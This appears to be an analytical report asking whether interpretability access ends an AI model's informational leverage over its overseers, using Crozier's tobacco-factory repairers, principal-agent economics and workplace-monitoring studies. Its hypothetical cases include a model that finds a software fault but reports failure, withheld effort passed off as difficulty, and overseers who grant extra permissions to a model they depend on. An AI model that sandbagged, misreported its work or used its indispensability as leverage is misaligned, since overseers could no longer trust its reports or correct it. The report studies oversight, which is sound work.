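# Whether interpretability access removes the information asymmetry behind organizational power

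## What are information asymmetry and interpretability?

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. A patient cannot check how carefully a doctor thought about a diagnosis. A landlord who gets a poor share of the harvest cannot tell whether the tenant was idle or the weather was bad. Economists mainly study which contracts work best in such relationships, while sociologists of organizations are more interested in the power that the better-informed side gains. Interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. It is relevant to information asymmetry because an AI model's overseers, meaning the people and institutions that train, check and direct it, can record every number the model computes, and no employer has had a comparable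 view of an employee.

### A stopped machine and a recorded model

When a cigarette machine stopped in a factory of the French state tobacco monopoly in the late 1950s, the head of the workshop had to ask the maintenance workers what was wrong and how long the repair would take. Kuty (1997) explains why in *L’analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*. The regulations let only maintenance workers repair machines. Those workers had hidden the plans, and they taught one another the tricks of the trade on the job. Head office in Paris had rules for nearly everything else in the workshop, but none that limited the repairers' discretion. If they said the job would take until evening, the head had no way to check. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier drew from cases like this one the general theory that people who control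 a source of uncertainty gain power over those it affects.

Suppose an overseer asks an AI model to repair a faulty piece of software, and after an hour the model reports that it cannot find the fault. Like the workshop head, the overseer cannot tell from the report whether the fault is very hard to find, the model stopped looking early, or it found the fault and left it out. But the overseer also has a copy of the model and the text it worked from, and can recover every number the model computed on the way to its answer. The workshop head had no such record of what went on in a repairer's mind. Even so, this access may not remove the information asymmetry altogether.

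### Hidden action and hidden information

The economist Kenneth Arrow sorted these problems into two types in *The Economics of Agency* (1984). Both involve a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it.

In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and the usual example is how much effort the agent makes. In Arrow's simplest model, the principal first announces the fee *s(x)* it will pay for each outcome *x*. The agent then picks an action *a*, and the outcome depends partly on *a* and partly on chance. The principal sees *x* but not *a*. The agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of *V(s(x)) − W(a)*, where *V* measures what the fee is worth to the agent and *W* measures how unpleasant the action is. Chance is essential because if the outcome depended on the action alone, the principal could work out *a* from *x*.

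Chance can hide carelessness when there are few outcomes to judge by. Suppose a diligent repairer gets a machine running within the hour 70% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. A workshop head who starts out undecided between the two, and then sees one long stoppage, should put the probability of carelessness at only five in eight. Over a hundred breakdowns, the head would expect about 30 long stoppages from the diligent repairer and 50 from the careless one, a gap that is hard to put down to luck. Arrow reports a theorem that a principal who keeps a running total of outcomes, and imposes a severe penalty once the total falls below a suitable threshold, will eventually catch a shirker with certainty and will very rarely punish a diligent agent. But the principal must already know what results diligent work would produce, and a head who has never seen the machine's plans may not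 know how long a repair should take.

In a hidden-information problem, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch everything the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do. Suppose a maintenance worker opens a casing, sees one worn bearing, and replaces the whole drive. The workshop head can watch the replacement but, without having seen the bearing, cannot know that a smaller repair would have been enough. Arrow's own example is a planned economy, in which factories may conceal how much they could produce because life is easier under a less demanding target. Arrow says the same thing happens inside firms that delegate decisions to their divisions.

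Many economists call the two types moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow thought these terms, which come from insurance, fit only special cases, but writers on AI have kept them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses *moral hazard* for cases where the principal cannot observe an AI system's internal operations, and *adverse selection* for cases where the principal has incomplete or misleading information about the system's capabilities before handing it a task. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) instead separates the problems by time, into hidden characteristics before delegation and hidden actions after it. This report uses Arrow's own terms because they are simpler, so a capability that a model has and its overseers do not know about counts as hidden information.

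Which type matters more for AI? An AI agent that works through a computer leaves a log of nearly everything it does to the outside world, so its outward actions are easier to see than a repairer's. The log has gaps of another kind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that a trace may show that the agent called a tool or sent a message, and still leave unclear which commitments, uncertainties or readings of the context made the step seem appropriate. That is close to watching the drive go in without having seen the bearing. Effort remains a problem too, because a log of failed attempts looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better. (To say that a model "knows" something means here only that the information is present in its computation and can affect its output. Whether a model finds anything unpleasant, as Arrow's agent finds work, is a separate matter,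 and the asymmetry does not depend on it.)

Asking a model for its reasons does little to reduce the information asymmetry. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) notes that an AI agent typically composes its explanation of a decision afterward. The paper also treats goal misalignment as a separate part of the problem, which seems right. People consult doctors because doctors know more than they do, and that knowledge becomes a danger when the two sides want different things.

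Economists' standard remedy is to look for more evidence. Suppose the principal can observe both the outcome *x* and another quantity *y*. If *y* carries information about the agent's action that *x* does not, Arrow reports that the principal can do better by making the fee depend on both, unless the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent who is indifferent can bear all the risk, so the principal doesn't need to know what the agent did. A complete record of a model's internal numbers could serve as a very large *y*, but the theorem assumes that the principal knows how *y* varies with the agent's action, which is hard to work out for those numbers.

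### What overseers can record

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the program again. The model computes the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic steps that involve two kinds of numbers. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations are lists of numbers that the model computes at each step for the given text.

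A single step is easy to write down. One unit, or neuron, of the network might take two incoming numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ and compute

*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are weights and *f* is a fixed rule, such as "replace negative numbers with zero". With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and 3, and *b* equal to −1, the sum is 3, so the activation *h* is 3. Change the second input from 1 to −1 and the sum is −3, so *h* is 0. A large model does this with thousands of inputs at a time and billions of weights, and it feeds the results of each layer of units into the next.

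Training sets a model's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the model on text whose continuation is already known, measures the model's prediction error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Later training strengthens whatever produces answers that people or other programs rate highly. According to Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, a single training step updates millions or billions of weights, and researchers understand the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not understand why it behaves as it does.

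Recording the activations is simple. Each one has to exist in the computer's memory before the next step can use it, and anyone who runs the program can add an instruction that copies it to a file. Overseers who have kept the text can also run it through a frozen copy of the model later and get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes extracting activations from such a frozen copy. The files get large. A model with a hundred layers that passes ten thousand numbers from each layer to the next would produce a million activations for every fragment of text, and a billion for a reply of a thousand fragments. Overseers need the weights, or permission from someone who has them, to record any of this. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally gets only its text.

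The numbers inside a model, called activations, don't come with labels. In ordinary software, a programmer who needs to store a temperature creates a variable and names it "temperature". Training has no such step, because it scores the model only on its output, not on how the numbers inside are arranged. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave the model's text unchanged, so an activation's position means nothing in itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with individual neurons, although some neurons are interpretable. Interpretability researchers try to supply labels after training, with tools that range from simple detectors for a single property to models that turn an activation into a sentence.

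### Access, comprehension and action

People who call for "transparency" in AI often mean several things at once. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on algorithmic accountability, argues that people sometimes wrongly equate being able to see a system with being able to understand and govern it. It helps to distinguish access, comprehension and action. Access is permission and the technical means to record a model's weights and activations. Comprehension is the ability to say correctly what the recorded numbers represent and how they led to the model's behaviour. Action is the ability to do something about what one has understood.

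The tobacco workshop shows that a person can have access to information without understanding it, or understand it without being able to act on it. If the missing plans were found, the workshop head would have access to them but might not be able to read an engineering drawing. Even a good drawing shows how the machine should work, not which part has failed. A head who could diagnose the fault might still have to wait for the maintenance workers to fix it. Kuty remarks that some workshop heads may have been as capable of doing repairs as the maintenance workers were, but the maintenance workers fiercely opposed any such repair and cited the regulations.

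The overseer of an AI model faces similar gaps. An overseer can have a file of a billion activations and still not know why the model reported failure. If someone reads the file and learns that the model had located the fault but left it out of its report, the overseer still needs a remedy, such as a way to retrain the model without damaging something else or an engineer who can finish the repair. Overseers may also understand the file only in part or misunderstand it, and a misunderstanding may leave them worse off than admitted ignorance would. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* allows that interpretability may reduce part of the asymmetry but warns against treating it as complete access to the agent's internal condition. Someone in particular also has to understand what the file shows. The 2018 article *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without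 a critical audience for what transparency reveals.

The three need not come in order. Overseers can switch off a model they do not understand, or retrain it based on its outputs alone, much as a factory can replace a broken machine without learning what was wrong with it. Where overseers can do this easily, differences in knowledge hardly matter.

### Leverage

Leverage is what one party can get another to concede because the other needs its co-operation. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, call uncertainty "the basic resource in any kind of bargaining", and the maintenance workers had plenty of it to bargain with. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, stresses that power in this sense is something people exchange within a relationship, and that those who depend less on others can demand something in return for their goodwill. On this view, a repairer's power over the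 workshop head depends on what the head needs from the repairer and what the head will put up with to get it.

The definition applies to an AI model whether or not the model is trying to win concessions. Overseers who need its work might make concessions by giving it wider permissions than they think wise, checking it less than they would like, or keeping it in service after it behaves in ways they cannot explain.

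If this leverage comes from the overseers' ignorance, a full record of the model's numbers looks like a good place to start removing it, though someone would still have to interpret the record. But ignorance may be only part of the source. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson looks back on a theory that grew out of Crozier's idea. He lists being hard to replace as a separate source of power, alongside the capacity to cope with uncertainty and a central place in other people's work, and recording a model's activations does not make the model easier to replace.

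## How does control of uncertainty give subordinates power?

The theory came out of Crozier's fieldwork. Musselin recounts that Crozier began studying the Paris centre for processing postal cheques in 1954 and surveying the state tobacco factories in 1956. His book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) draws on both, but the tobacco research made it famous, because the most powerful people in the workshops turned out to be those who repaired the machines.

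### The tobacco factories

The monopoly ran fourteen factories from a head office in Paris. A typical workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers and between 60 and 120 production workers, four-fifths of them women. Kuty describes how little anyone on site could decide. Head office set the expected output of each machine. When a production worker was absent, the workshop head had to ask for volunteers in order of seniority and, if nobody volunteered, send the most junior. The director could not hire or dismiss anyone, or move people to the jobs that suited them best. Superiors could not use promotion to influence their staff either, because the monopoly recruited each category of worker separately and from outside.

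Crozier found the workplace tense even though these rules left little to argue about, and most of the tension came from breakdowns. Production workers received their full wages only if they reached 85% of the output norm. They lost money if they fell short for any reason, including a slow repair. The maintenance workers therefore had an influence over those wages that the workshop head lacked.

Three-quarters of the production workers told Crozier they got on well with the maintenance worker for their own machine, but fewer spoke well of maintenance workers as a group. Kuty interprets this gap as a sign of hostility that people found hard to voice. That is plausible, though people often think better of someone they know than of that person's group. The evidence from the workshop heads is stronger. They and the maintenance workers criticized each other openly, and about half of the maintenance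 workers saw no real use for a workshop head. Yet when Crozier asked the heads whether the maintenance workers were competent, a third declined to answer.

The maintenance workers knew their position was precarious, because no official document gave them such influence. They hid the plans and taught their tricks only to one another, which helped protect their position. They also kept their diagnoses and their real work as secret as they could, according to *L'analyse stratégique de M. Crozier (1922-2013)*, a teaching text on the case. They led the factory's trade union too, so a quarrel with one of them could quickly become a quarrel with the union.

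The same thing happened one level up. Each factory had a technical engineer in charge of maintenance, who officially answered to an assistant director from the École Polytechnique, one of France's most selective schools. The assistant directors could not check the engineers' work, because maintenance ran on knacks and rules of thumb that their elite education had not taught them and the engineers refused to share. Kuty reports that engineers across France behaved very much alike, although most knew only two or three of their colleagues. This is good evidence that the position produced the behaviour, because fourteen factories are unlikely to have found the same unusual personality by chance.

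### Rules, gaps and more rules

Crozier thought the one large gap in the rules mattered so much because of the rules themselves. French public employees disliked depending on a superior's whims, and impersonal rules protected them from it. If rules settle what each person does and when they are promoted, a superior has no favours to give or threats to make. Subordinates lose their bargaining power too, because they have no choices left to bargain with. Crozier remarks that each of them is as independent, in a sense, as someone who does not work for a salary.

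Rules never cover every case, so somebody has to interpret and extend them. If that person works alongside the people affected, those people can again apply personal pressure. Decisions therefore move up to a level where nobody can apply that pressure, which takes them away from the people with first-hand knowledge of the problem and gives them to people without it.

Rules and centralization also isolate the ranks from one another. Nobody can move up a rank by impressing superiors, so people look to their peers, who expect loyalty. Little information travels upward. Kuty asks why subordinates would describe how they really arrange their work when their superiors could then take those arrangements away.

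However many rules head office writes, some matters stay uncertain. French civil servants have often shown this with the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which they bring an office to a halt by obeying every regulation to the letter. People who control the matters that stay uncertain gain what Crozier calls parallel power, meaning power that the official hierarchy does not provide for. Those who depend on them resent this power, all the more because the organization has gone to such lengths to restrain official superiors. They ask for protection, and head office can respond only as it always has, with more rules and more centralization.

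In a hypothetical example, head office responds to complaints about slow repairs by requiring the maintenance worker to record the cause and length of every stoppage on a form. Nobody else in the workshop can judge whether the entries are true. The maintenance worker now has a document that supports their account, and the workshop head has one more regulation to apply. Crozier calls the general pattern a vicious circle, and defines a bureaucratic organization as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors".

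The circle continues until problems build up into a crisis that forces a change from the top. Personal authority then counts again for a short time. In the tobacco factories, this happened when the monopoly reorganized a plant. New machines and production lines gave the directors decisions to make, and they regained the initiative until routine returned.

### Why rarer uncertainties give more power

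According to Crozier, parallel power "increases in direct ratio to its rarity", so an organization that eliminates nine uncertainties out of ten would not eliminate most of the power that rests on them. He gives the example of low-ranking employees in French public agencies whose opinion may be decisive in important matters simply because they happen to hold a strategic post in an over-regulated system.

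Suppose, as a simplified example, that three things are uncertain in a workshop: when the tobacco will arrive, who will work on which machine, and how long repairs will take. The workshop head controls staffing and can trade assignments for faster repairs, for example by moving a maintenance worker's relative to an easier machine. Then head office fixes deliveries by timetable and staffing by seniority. The maintenance worker still controls only the repairs, but he now has more power because the workshop head has nothing left to offer him in exchange.

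A second reason is that the remaining uncertainty affects more of what people care about. Because the tobacco factories belonged to a monopoly, they did not have to worry about losing customers to competitors. Kuty points out that an ordinary company's survival might depend on its sales staff, who might then matter more than the people in production. In the tobacco factories, no outside threat of that kind drew attention away from breakdowns.

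Crozier did not measure power or count uncertainties, so "direct ratio" should not be taken literally. In the book's introduction, he says that his models apply directly only to the organizations he studied, and that they provide examples rather than laws. Still, he suggests that the tendency is widespread. As organizations become more standardized and predictable, he writes, they seem to depend more and more on people they cannot do without.

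Crozier says that experts have a stronger position in a tightly regulated organization only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized". To rationalize a task is to break it into steps that somebody else can prescribe, check and, if necessary, carry out. Once a task has been rationalized, the expert who does it has to follow rules like other employees.

Whether a task can be rationalized depends partly on the people who do it. In a passage from the French edition, reprinted in *L'analyse stratégique de M. Crozier (1922-2013)*, Crozier describes an irresistible tendency to make oneself indispensable and to keep the basis of one's power uncertain, out of others' reach and even irrational. The technical engineers resisted changes in technology that might affect maintenance, for the same reason that the maintenance workers hid the plans. But such resistance can fail, and nothing inherent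 in maintenance prevents its rationalization. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* gives the history of that process in the decades when Crozier was visiting the factories.

### A margin of liberty

Crozier and his former student Erhard Friedberg turned these findings into a general theory of co-operation, published in French in 1977 and in English, as *Actors and Systems*, in 1980. The book treats power as an exchange. In Musselin's example, Odile has power over John if she can get him to behave as she wishes. John usually has power over Odile at the same time, since most tasks need the co-operation of both.

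What each person can obtain depends on their margin of liberty, Crozier and Friedberg's term for the range of things a person could do or refuse to do in a given situation. A zone of uncertainty is a matter that affects other people's work and whose outcome they can't predict or settle without the person who controls it. A maintenance worker who might finish a repair in an hour or take all afternoon has a margin of liberty, and the length of the stoppage is a zone of uncertainty for everyone else. Roggero writes that controlling such a zone lets a person set the "terms of exchange" to some extent and keep their own behaviour more or less unpredictable.

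Musselin stresses that what Crozier calls a strategy is the analyst's reconstruction of why a person's behaviour makes sense, and that the person is seldom conscious of it. This answers critics who accuse Crozier of seeing schemers everywhere, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. Crozier and Friedberg tell researchers to assume that any behaviour, however senseless it looks, follows some logic, and an investigator who starts from that assumption will usually find one. The theory is better supported where it predicts something that could have turned out otherwise, such as the engineers' similar conduct in factories that had little contact with one another.

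Their book lists four sources of this power: a skill that is hard to replace, links with the outside world that the organization depends on, control over how information travels, and knowledge of how to use the organization's own rules. The maintenance workers had the skill and the union's connections outside the factory. They also controlled what others learned about a stoppage, and they could cite the regulations against any workshop head who tried to make a repair.

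Rules, the fourth source, are meant to reduce uncertainty but can also create it. Crozier and Friedberg distinguish "objective" uncertainties, which come from technology or markets and which nobody can remove in the short run, from "artificial" ones, which an organization creates when it distributes authority, sets channels of information or imposes legal constraints. A rule creates an artificial uncertainty whenever somebody can choose whether to insist on it. For example, a foreman who could report a worker's lateness but does not has done the worker a favour, and may expect one back. Crozier credits the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner with showing that supervisors and workers both bargain in this way.

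In the monopoly's stoppages, the risk of a breakdown was an objective uncertainty, but head office had created an artificial one with a regulation that allowed only a dozen people to make repairs. A workshop head with the right skills could have ended some stoppages within minutes, so part of the maintenance workers' power came from the regulation rather than the machinery.

The same book briefly dismisses the "transparent society" as one of several "half-baked utopias". A note adds only that such schemes leave out any thinking about power, but the rest of the book's argument supplies the reasons. People who work together want different things and have some choice about how hard to co-operate, and making that choice visible to everyone does not remove it. The book also predicts that organizations will ignore information that threatens somebody's position. In a passage that Kuty quotes, it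 argues that only power can fight power, and so proposes letting more people take part in power relations with more freedom.

This works as an objection to the idea that openness would abolish power, but openness could still weaken particular groups. If every workshop head had learned how the machines worked and had permission to mend them, the maintenance workers would have lost a good deal of their power. Crozier and Friedberg themselves accept that automatic devices can handle a problem that contains no uncertainty. The effect of better information on power therefore depends on which uncertainties it would remove.

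### Ignorance or dependence

The maintenance workers in the tobacco case may have been powerful because nobody else knew what they were doing or because nobody else could get the machines running. Both were true in the factories, so it is hard to decide between these explanations from the case as a whole. The rule that experts lose their power when someone rationalizes their task does not settle the question either, because a written procedure lets a superior check the work and also lets another person do it.

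One incident, from an account by Crozier that Kuty reproduces, comes closer to separating them. A workshop head who knew machines well had joined the monopoly only a few weeks earlier, after a long career in private industry. When an important piece of equipment stopped, the maintenance worker took off a few parts, checked some connections and announced that the problem was serious and that production would have to stop until he found the cause. The two men quarrelled. The workshop head then looked for the fault himself, found that it was much less serious than the maintenance worker had said, and traced it to the bad upkeep of one part.

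The workshop head thought he had caught the maintenance worker out, and demanded an exemplary punishment. His immediate superior tried to calm him down. The technical engineer refused to listen and told him that workshop heads were not competent in technical matters. The director thanked him warmly for his zeal but said there was not enough proof to punish the worker. The director later told Crozier that if he had punished the worker, the whole maintenance department would have gone on strike with the engineer's support and could easily have paralysed the factory. He added that head office would probably not have stood up to the unions over such a slight and ambiguous affair. The workshop head soon left the monopoly.

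By the end of that day, the workshop head knew what was wrong with the machine and had good reason to think that the maintenance worker had neglected it. This knowledge gained him nothing. The maintenance worker could still deny doing anything wrong, and it was one man's word against another's. The factory also still needed the maintenance department.

The director's account suggests that the second obstacle mattered more, but the two were connected. He expected head office to abandon him partly because the affair was ambiguous, and a clear record of the neglect might have won him its support and reduced sympathy for the strikers. This is also only one incident, told by a director who had an interest in presenting his retreat as the sensible choice. Even so, it shows that a superior can learn the truth and remain just as dependent as before.

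The American sociologist Richard Emerson had by then given the second reading an exact form, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In Emerson's theory, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide, and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere. B's power over A is simply equal to A's dependence on B:

*P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B).

Knowledge does not appear in the definition. It matters only if it changes what A wants or what alternatives A has.

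Emerson also described four ways an unequal dependence may change. The more dependent side can come to want less, find another supplier, offer the stronger side something it learns to value, or join with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to go. Emerson was not writing about the tobacco factories, but most of these responses are easy to recognize there. The workshop heads came to want less, and Kuty describes them as resigned and uninvolved, with their energies elsewhere. The regulations and the missing plans stopped them from finding another supplier. The production workers did better because the maintenance workers needed them in the union. The union's leaders sometimes hinted that they might form a separate one, but they knew that a split would weaken them too. None of this required anyone to find out what the maintenance workers knew.

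Emerson's theory can explain why the maintenance workers took so much trouble over secrecy, which a defender of the first reading might raise as an objection. The secrets kept alternatives scarce, because without the plans even a willing mechanic from outside would have had to work out the machine from scratch.

But secrecy also gave the maintenance workers an advantage that fits Emerson's definition of power less well. Emerson measured power by the resistance it can overcome. A repairer who says a job will take until evening, then finishes it in an hour, gets a free afternoon without bargaining for it. The workshop head does not resist because he does not know there is anything to resist. This works because the repairer has deniability, the ability to pass off withheld effort as bad luck or difficulty. Deniability should therefore be considered separately, alongside dependence.

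In the 1971 theory mentioned earlier, David Hickson and colleagues make a related correction to the idea of "controlling uncertainty". A department gains power only by coping with uncertainty so that others don't have to, not from the uncertainty itself. A maintenance department that couldn't repair the machines would be as helpless as everyone else, however well it kept its secrets.

### What sight and substitution each remove

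An illustrative calculation, not taken from Crozier, helps distinguish deniability from dependence. Suppose a machine has stopped and the workshop head wants a mechanic to repair it. Let *L* be the head's loss if the mechanic withholds help and nobody else steps in, and let *R* be the extra cost of getting the same repair elsewhere. In return for helping, the mechanic wants a concession that would cost the head *c*.

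The head can concede and lose *c*, leave the machine idle and lose *L*, or go elsewhere and lose *R*. Conceding makes sense only if *c* is no larger than *L* and no larger than *R*. The mechanic's leverage is therefore at most the smaller of the two:

leverage ≤ min(*L*, *R*).

Suppose that an idle machine would cost 3,000 francs in lost production, and that an outside contractor would charge 2,500 francs more than the mechanic. The mechanic can then win a concession worth at most 2,500 francs, because the head would do better to call the contractor than to concede more. The mechanic will usually get less. If the mechanic loses nothing by refusing and the two sides split the 2,500 francs evenly, the concession will be worth 1,250 francs.

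Suppose the head can now watch the mechanic work and understands everything there is to see. The mechanic finds the fault in ten minutes, puts down the tools and says the machine is beyond repair. The head knows this is false and can prove it. But an idle machine still costs 3,000 and the contractor still charges 2,500 extra, so the ceiling is unchanged.

The mechanic can now no longer refuse in secret, so the head can punish a refusal, say with a fine of 1,000 francs. The mechanic would rather do the repair for nothing than refuse and pay the fine. The price under an even split therefore falls from 1,250 francs to 750, the midpoint between the head paying the mechanic 2,500, the most the head would pay, and the mechanic paying 1,000 to avoid the fine. Watching weakens the mechanic's bargaining position, but the head still needs the mechanic just as much.

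The threat of a fine works only if the head can afford to carry it out. If the other mechanics would respond with a strike that costs 20,000 francs, the head will not provoke one to avoid a concession worth 2,500, and the mechanic knows it. The tobacco director faced the same problem in a workshop with a dozen maintenance workers. Any one of them could be replaced, but because they acted together, the director risked losing the help of all of them by punishing one.

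A usable manual, by contrast, lowers *R*. Suppose it lets someone else in the workshop do the repair for an extra 400 francs. *R* falls to 400, and so does the ceiling. The head may never find out whether the mechanic was lazy, incompetent or honestly baffled, but has much less reason to care. As with the tobacco factories' missing plans, *R* falls only if somebody can follow the manual and the regulations let them use it.

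The head could instead lower *L*. A spare machine that limits the loss to 200 francs would lower the ceiling to 200 francs without anyone learning anything about repairs or the mechanic.

| Change | *L* | *R* | Ceiling on leverage | Can the mechanic pass off refusal as difficulty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Yes |
| The head watches and understands | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | No |
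| A usable manual | 3,000 | 400 | 400 | Less easily |
| A spare machine | 200 | 2,500 | 200 | Yes |

The entry for the manual reads "less easily" because a manual also says how long a repair should take. The head can judge the mechanic against that standard, but the manual doesn't prove what happened on a particular day.

Information can also lower leverage by correcting the head's estimate of *R*, since the head acts on that estimate. A head who wrongly believes that a contractor would charge 6,000 francs extra will concede up to 3,000, the cost of the idle machine. Calling a contractor would bring that limit back down to 2,500. This information is about the head's alternatives, so the head could not have obtained it by watching the mechanic.

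Watching subordinates, then, removes their deniability, but ending dependence on them takes a substitute. Someone who watches enough repairs may be able to write a manual that lets others do them. The maintenance workers seem to have understood this when they passed on their skills only by hand and only to one another. But writing the manual is a separate job from watching, and it may be much harder. Studies of watched workers can show how much power people lose when they are watched but no one has written the manual. For the overseers of an AI model, a perfect reading of its activations would correspond to the second row of the table.

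## Do people lose that power when they are watched?

Economists have good reason to expect a superior to gain from watching. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the theorem that Arrow later reported. It shows that extra evidence of an agent's effort is worth using and can benefit both sides, even if it is very noisy, as long as it adds something to what the outcome already reveals. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard this as the most robust result in their work on hidden action.

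The workshop head expected 30 long stoppages in 100 breakdowns from a diligent repairer and 50 from a careless one. Suppose that 20 of the long stoppages for each repairer happened because head office sent a spare part late. Late parts are equally common for both, so a head who learns that a part was late should go back to even odds. The remaining long stoppages number 10 for the diligent repairer and 30 for the careless one, so a head who learns that no part was late should raise the probability of carelessness from five in eight to three in four. With this information, the head can stop punishing repairers for late parts and respond more firmly to the other long stoppages.

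Holmstrom's own example also involves a repairman, whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. The owner earns 1 for each unit of running time. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 and require an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time *x*, the best contract pays (1/4 + *x*/2)², and the repairman chooses an effort of 1/2. That payment averages 5/16, so the repairman earns more for half the effort, while the owner's average profit falls from 3/4 to 3/16. The figures depend on how much weight the contract gives each side's interests (here the repairman's count half as much as the owner's), but they give some idea of what deniability can be worth to the person who has it.

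The theorem assumes that the principal will do whatever the contract says. The tobacco director would not have done so, because punishing the maintenance worker risked a strike. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that a threat of punishment can become less credible to an agent when the principal can learn about the agent's performance more easily.

For example, a head might threaten to replace any repairer whose machines stand idle for more than ten hours a month. A head who knows only the number of hours has little reason to spare anyone, but one who has watched a skilled repairer through a month of bad luck will want to keep that repairer. The repairer can foresee this, so has less reason to worry about exceeding the limit. The repairer has less deniability when watched, but the head also learns how much the workshop would lose by replacing them.

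### Seeing actions and seeing consequences

Being watched can also change what people do with their knowledge. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) considers an expert who wants to seem competent, perhaps because the principal will later decide whether to keep them. It distinguishes information about the consequences of the expert's action from information about the action itself. In a workshop, the consequence is whether the machine runs again, and the action is which part the repairer worked on.

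Prat's numerical example can be applied to repairs. Half of all repairers are able, but no repairer knows whether they are one of them. A stopped machine is equally likely to have a wiring fault or a gearbox fault. Able repairers always recognize a wiring fault but can only guess when the fault is in the gearbox, and the other repairers guess in both cases. If repairers act on their own diagnoses, they fix three-quarters of wiring faults and half of gearbox faults, or five-eighths of all faults.

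If the head sees only whether the machine runs again, repairers protect their reputations by following their own diagnosis, since that gives them the best chance of success. If the head also sees which part they worked on, opening the gearbox puts their reputations at risk. An able repairer never mistakes a wiring fault for a gearbox fault, so anyone who makes that mistake is not able. A repairer who works on the wiring looks more likely to be able if they are right, and no worse than before if they are wrong. Every repairer therefore works on the wiring, whatever they found. Only half of the machines run again, and the head learns nothing about who is able.

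The result depends on how much the less impressive choice hurts a repairer's reputation. Prat's condition implies that if able repairers also recognized at least three-quarters of gearbox faults, repairers could act on their own diagnosis even while watched, and the head would gain from watching. Prat also suggests releasing information about a decision only once people can judge its results. Sweden's freedom of information law works this way, giving citizens no right to information about a public decision until the authorities implement it.

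In Prat's model, the principal can safely observe consequences. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that this may not hold when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. An expert who expects the principal to learn the outcome may favour whichever answer is more likely to be right, even when missing the rarer problem would do far more harm.

The repairers in Prat's example can no longer hide what they did, so they have lost some deniability. But the head still doesn't know what they found when they examined the machine, and still needs that knowledge to get machines running. Watching the repairers has made this hidden information problem worse, because they no longer act on what they know.

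Employers increasingly watch the kind of thing that Prat warns about. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's review of research on observation at work, finds that the focus of observation has shifted from an organization's results to the detailed activities of individuals. Employers now use technology to observe people, who used to be the ones observing the technology.

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) tested how being watched affected workers at a Chinese factory that was then the world's second largest maker of mobile phones. The study used participant observers and a field experiment in which Bernstein screened some production lines from view. Output on those lines rose. The screens hid the workers' actions but not the consequences, since the amount they produced was still visible.

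The reason probably differed slightly from the one in Prat's model. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), which presents Bernstein's findings to managers, reports that employees who feel exposed hide anything unusual to avoid having to explain it, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether. A worker who has found a quicker way to fit a part may go back to the official method when a manager walks past, even if nobody's reputation for skill is at stake. Screens may also change how often people are distracted or how well a group works together, so higher output alone does not prove that workers had been hiding better methods.

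If workers had been hiding their improvements to the process, watching them in the open factory did not end their managers' dependence on them for those improvements. It did not fully remove deniability either, since workers could still perform the approved method for show. The screens made concealment less necessary, and the factory benefited from knowledge that its managers still could not see.

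### Who owns the truck

American trucking shows a clearer loss of power. Until on-board computers began to spread in the late 1980s, a trucking firm knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. Drivers could speed for several hours, take a long break and still arrive on time, while the firm paid for the extra wear on the engine. One solution was to use drivers who owned their trucks and so paid for the wear themselves.

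Ownership also gave drivers bargaining power. A truck earns more if it carries another load on the way home, and dispatchers often arrange that load only as the truck nears its destination. By convention, drivers who own their trucks can refuse it, and dispatchers complained that these refusals made it hard to plan. Baker and Hubbard point out in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) that an owner who quits far from base can drive away, while a company driver has to find a way home.

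Trip recorders, a type of on-board computer that cost about $500 in 1992, logged a truck's speed, acceleration and stops. Baker and Hubbard studied the effect of on-board computers using census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had them, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1% between the surveys. Baker and Hubbard also compared narrow categories of work, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated trailers from California, and found that driver ownership fell most where the computers spread most. They estimate that the computers account for a quarter to a half of the overall decline.

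Firms did not install the computers at random, so some other change in a category might have encouraged both the computers and company ownership. Baker and Hubbard therefore used the type of cargo to predict which trucks would get computers. Firms that carry petroleum, for instance, may want records to show their insurers, a reason that has little to do with bargaining over the trip home. This method produced the higher estimate. It assumes that cargo had no other connection with changes in ownership, which is reasonable but hard to prove.

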